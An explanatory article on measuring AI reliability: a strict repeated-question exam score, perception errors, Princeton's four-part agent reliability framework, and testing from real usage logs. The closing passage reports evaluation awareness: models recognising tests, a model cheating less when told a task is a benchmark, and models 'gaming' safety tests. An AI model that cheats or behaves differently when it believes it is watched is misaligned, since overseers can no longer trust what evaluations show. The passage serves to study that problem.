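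The 86% is therefore mostly the result of a small error rate over several questions, and it isn't evidence of a separate weakness. The figure is still useful to a business that needs many simple steps to go right in a row. The strict measure also magnifies rare problems other than wrong answers. Safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6% of its tries, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

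The human results also help interpret the 86%. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly. Someone with that chance on each of four independent questions would get all four right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues attribute the human errors to slips. They didn't test people repeatedly or on the variants, so a person's family score is unknown.

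#### Where the errors were

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed on 84% of the cases it checked. The percentages also depend on the mix of questions, since more than half include an image.

Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. In about 8% of wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and answered the original version.

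Models often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions in that family produced only 11 failures in total. A developer who tested just one of those three could easily have concluded that the models had mastered the skill.

Because the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed, the exam is a stress test and does not estimate how often models err in everyday use. An estimate would need a random sample of everyday questions, including the many that every model answers correctly. Kelly and colleagues make the same point about their sample. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the scores don't just reflect the failures used to choose the questions. But newer models may share weaknesses with the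 models used for selection, and the exam overrepresents those weaknesses by design.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

An agent takes many steps, and a mistake can change a real account or delete a file. In February 2026, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to measure more than an agent's success rate. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

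| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, steps and cost | They ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when conditions change | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
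| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | A language model checked for violations and graded their severity |

Twelve metrics make up the four dimensions. For outcome consistency, the researchers calculate the share of runs p̂ in which the agent succeeds on a task, then average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds in all five or none scores 1. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. With only five runs, even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average.

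Rabanser and colleagues define robustness as the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Their main predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference, across tasks, between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Overall reliability is the mean of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. They leave out safety because averaging it with the rest could hide rare but serious harm.

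Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. They report that two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

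The published scores suggest that even the small improvement in overall reliability may be due in large part to higher accuracy. The agent with the lowest overall reliability was 16.7% accurate, and the agent with the highest was 74.6% accurate.

| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |
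| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |

About three quarters of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which, as measured here, depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, while one that succeeds on 50% and always reports 50% scores 0.75. Yet both state their overall success rate correctly, and neither can tell which tasks it will fail. Robustness was already close to its maximum for the least reliable agent, so it had little room to improve, which makes the average look flatter.

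The individual dimensions are more informative than the total. Agents usually handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions lowered the most sensitive agent's accuracy by about a quarter. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, they were not noticeably better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, and some were worse.

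Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violations' frequency and average severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as one that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks. Frequency and severity are also published separately, so readers can tell these agents apart.

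These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software. The τ-bench results predate the newest models and use only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the family score rose from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, so repeated success on simple questions can improve quickly. But that test has no tools or long sequences of actions, so it doesn't show whether agents have improved as much.

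Reliability needs a separate measure because current agents are far from perfect, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. But if an agent fails on the same 10% of tasks every time, a company can learn to send those tasks to staff. If it fails on a different 10% each day, staff may have to check everything.

### Can tests built from real usage solve the problem?

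Developers can apply operational testing to a language model by drawing a random sample of past conversations, removing personal details and having experts judge the answers. The test inputs then reflect the mix that users send, including their own wording and spelling mistakes. If the conversations are recent, the average error on them estimates everyday performance much better than a score on exam questions or harmful prompts.

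Usage logs also reflect what people thought the model could do. Suppose a model errs on 30% of questions about charts and 2% of everything else, and users have learned not to send it charts. If charts make up 1% of the log, the measured error is about 2.3%. If a new feature then raises the share of charts to 20%, the error rises to 7.6%, even though the model hasn't changed. Attackers can also shift the mix on purpose. As with any test set, a sample of the log may be too small to measure rare failures reliably.

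Recorded conversations also can't show how a customer would have responded to a different agent. Suppose an airline's old agent began by asking for a booking number, and the customer gave it. If the new agent asks for a surname instead, the record contains no reply to that question. An agent's actions help determine its later inputs, so its inputs come from a distribution Q_f that depends on the agent f. A tester can use a simulated customer, who may not behave like a real one, or run a small supervised trial with real customers. The trial is more realistic, but an error can make someone miss a flight.

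Even a test with perfectly matched requests can mislead if the model recognises that it is a test and behaves differently. Anthropic looked for this in automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found evidence linking recognition of a test to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to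 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative. Other companies' models also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' recognition of tests rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.
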